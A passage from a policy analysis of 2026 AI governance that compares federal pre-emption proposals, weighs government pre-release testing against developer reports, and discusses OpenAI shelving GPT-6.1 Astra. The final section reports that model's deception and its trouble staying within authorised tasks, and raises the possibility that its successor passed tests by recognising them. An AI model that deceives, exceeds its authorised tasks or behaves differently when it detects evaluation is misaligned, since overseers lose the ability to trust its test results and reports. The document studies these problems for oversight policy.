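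The article on the OECD's blog presents the framework as a complement to EU law, and so does *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a page on Futurium, a European Commission website. Reporting to the OECD does not by itself make a company compliant with the AI Act, even where the report and the Act cover closely matching subjects.

### Proposals for a single federal framework

In the United States, several proposals from 2026 would replace state-law duties outright through pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In March, the White House framework in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to create no new federal body to make rules for AI. It would leave states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

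Two more detailed proposals followed in June, within days of President Trump's order. OpenAI published a blueprint that would write the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, add a compulsory government test and then pre-empt the states. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes through it clause by clause. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The table takes its terms from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

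| | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model |
| Government test before release | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Not required |
| Power to stop a release | None for CAISI | None for CAISI; attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction |
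| Outside auditors | Yearly audits; CAISI certifies assessors for separate technical checks | CAISI licenses auditors, who also judge whether a company's framework is adequate |
| Incident reports | For deployed models | To CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| State laws | Pre-empted where they cover the same frontier safety risks | Pre-empted for three years where they specifically target model development |

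The draft would be stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Its fines run up to $1 million a day, so a company that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California, it could owe $1 million if a court counted the delay as one violation. Auditors would judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough as well as whether staff follow it. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company has that job. The Commerce Secretary could also make rules that set minimum quality standards, according to a Q&A from Trahan's office. ARI argued in 2025 that a federal law needs this power because a law that leaves standards to companies cannot keep up with the technology.

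It is less clear how much state law would disappear. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could pre-empt all three states' frontier laws. But the draft spares state laws on the use or deployment of AI, so California could argue that its transparency report requirement survives, because the report is due when a company deploys a model. Khan expects similar disputes over OpenAI's phrase "the same frontier safety risks". California's suit against OpenAI looks safer, since it relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which the draft would not pre-empt.

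Pre-emption would reduce paperwork only slightly for the developer in the example, which already uses one system card for both states and would still have to make every European filing. The larger benefit would be protection from laws that other states might pass later.

Khan's main worry about the blueprint is that pre-emption can take effect on the day a law does, while test methods, certified assessors and agreed definitions take years. In the meantime, the state duties would be gone and the federal ones would not yet work. The draft carries some of the same risk. If CAISI needed 18 months to license its first auditors, half of the three-year pre-emption would pass without the audits meant to make up for it.

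The blueprint would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If six companies submitted models at once and CAISI could finish only four tests in time, two companies could release their models untested. A company with something to hide would have a reason to submit when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline in such cases, which would delay the release by some weeks but keep the test.

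Another gap became clear a few weeks after OpenAI wrote the blueprint. The blueprint's incident reports cover deployed models, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The blueprint's periodic technical checks would also cover powerful models used internally, but they depend on assessors who do not yet exist.

Anthropic took a different position eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, it proposed testing based on the Federal Aviation Administration's approach, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. So the two companies agree that the government should test models before release, but disagree about whether a bad result should stop the release.

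Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a bill on 23 July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require public reports before deployment and yearly independent audits, according to BillTrack50. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). November's midterm elections may improve the chances of this bill or something stricter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

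### What a review costs and what it adds

The first argument for relying on reports is cost. Salesforce complained on the OECD's blog that fragmented rules are a primary hurdle to responsible AI adoption, because definitions of risk and transparency differ between countries. That supports common rules more than it supports reports, since most of the duplication in the calendar above is in documents. Once a test exists, running it can be cheap. AISI's 12 attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 worth of the model, at a median of $168 a run. The larger expense was building the network, which took AISI and its partner five months, and they can use it again for other models.

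Delay is a more serious concern, because a month matters to a company whose flagship model may be out of date within a few months. But a test delays a release only if it starts late, overruns or finds a fault. In the example, the NSA's early access ends on 1 February, and CAISI and AISI test the model during the month that the company spends working with its partners. A deadline deals with overruns, and delaying the release of a model with a fault is the purpose of testing.

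Governments also lack people who can do this work. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This favours letting developers design their own precautions. It is a weaker reason for relying on developers' reports alone, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and they recommend close oversight and an urgent increase in regulators' capacity. An agency without experts would also struggle to spot what is missing from a Model Report.

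Khan counts roughly five frontier companies in the United States, few enough for the government to assess them itself instead of building a private industry of assessors. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, or $20 million for each of the five companies if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Khan expects most of such a budget to go to salaries and secure computing facilities rather than to running tests.

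The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. If the NSA receives a copy of a model's weights, spies have one more place to steal them from. If the NSA instead tests the model on the developer's servers, the developer could see the agency's secret attack methods in the server logs. Officials can reduce one risk by accepting more of the other. A public report avoids both risks, which may not be worth taking for a model with modest abilities.

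A government that can delay a release can also favour its friends, and might hurry one company's review while finding reasons to prolong a critic's. The White House's request that developers withhold models from AISI, which it later reversed, shows that politics can affect even voluntary testing. Officials who cannot block a release, as in OpenAI's blueprint, have less power to reward or punish companies. Fixed deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal would also limit abuse, but the June order does not publicly provide for the last two. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the decision has real value, but objects that the blueprint removes the system's only means of blocking a release, and that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe a model has helped to cause.

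Despite these drawbacks, a government test offers questions the developer did not choose, knowledge the developer does not have and a tester whose income does not depend on the developer. The strongest argument for using private evaluators instead is that they can also choose their own questions, and can be financially independent if somebody else pays them. METR takes no fee from developers, and SecureBio's findings on biology were more useful to the public than anything CAISI published about the same model. This argument is persuasive for many kinds of test, but not for those that rely on secret attack methods. Developers would also still control access, because a private evaluator has no more right than AISI to demand a model.

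How far a report can replace a test therefore depends on the claim. A report is enough for a claim about which languages a model supports, because customers will notice an error within a day and it will do little harm. A claim that staff follow the company's security rules needs an auditor with access to records, and testing the model would add little. A claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen needs independent testing before release, because customers cannot check it safely and a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

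A report may also be enough when a model closely resembles one that outsiders have already tested, which is the reasoning behind the EU Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence for leaving the judgement to developers. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI acted on its own results, and no government had the power to make it cancel the launch.

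An outside review could hardly have improved on that outcome, and some reviews would have missed the problem. The June order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model could deceive its users and exceed its instructions without scoring any higher on it. AISI or CAISI might have chosen to test for such behaviour if OpenAI had shared the model with them.

The case is less informative about what happens when a developer interprets similar results more favorably. A company that shelves a model has a reason to explain why it did not release it, but a company that releases a model after a borderline result can describe that result in one sentence of its system card, and readers may never learn how close the decision was. A count of known cancellations therefore cannot show how often developers make the wrong choice.

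Shelving a model also reduces what the company has to report. A release report is required only if the model is released, so OpenAI may never have to disclose the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. California would receive a summary only if OpenAI had assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally. That duty matters because staff might still use a model that the company has decided not to sell.

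The missing results would have been most useful in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news about its predecessor. The new model might have met the company's standards because OpenAI had corrected the deception, because the tests had changed, or because the model was better at recognising tests. OpenAI had noted that GPT-6.2 Astra tended to recognise them. An outside tester with access to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 could have given both models the same unpublished tasks, compared their rates of deception and checked whether the improvement persisted when the tasks looked like ordinary work.
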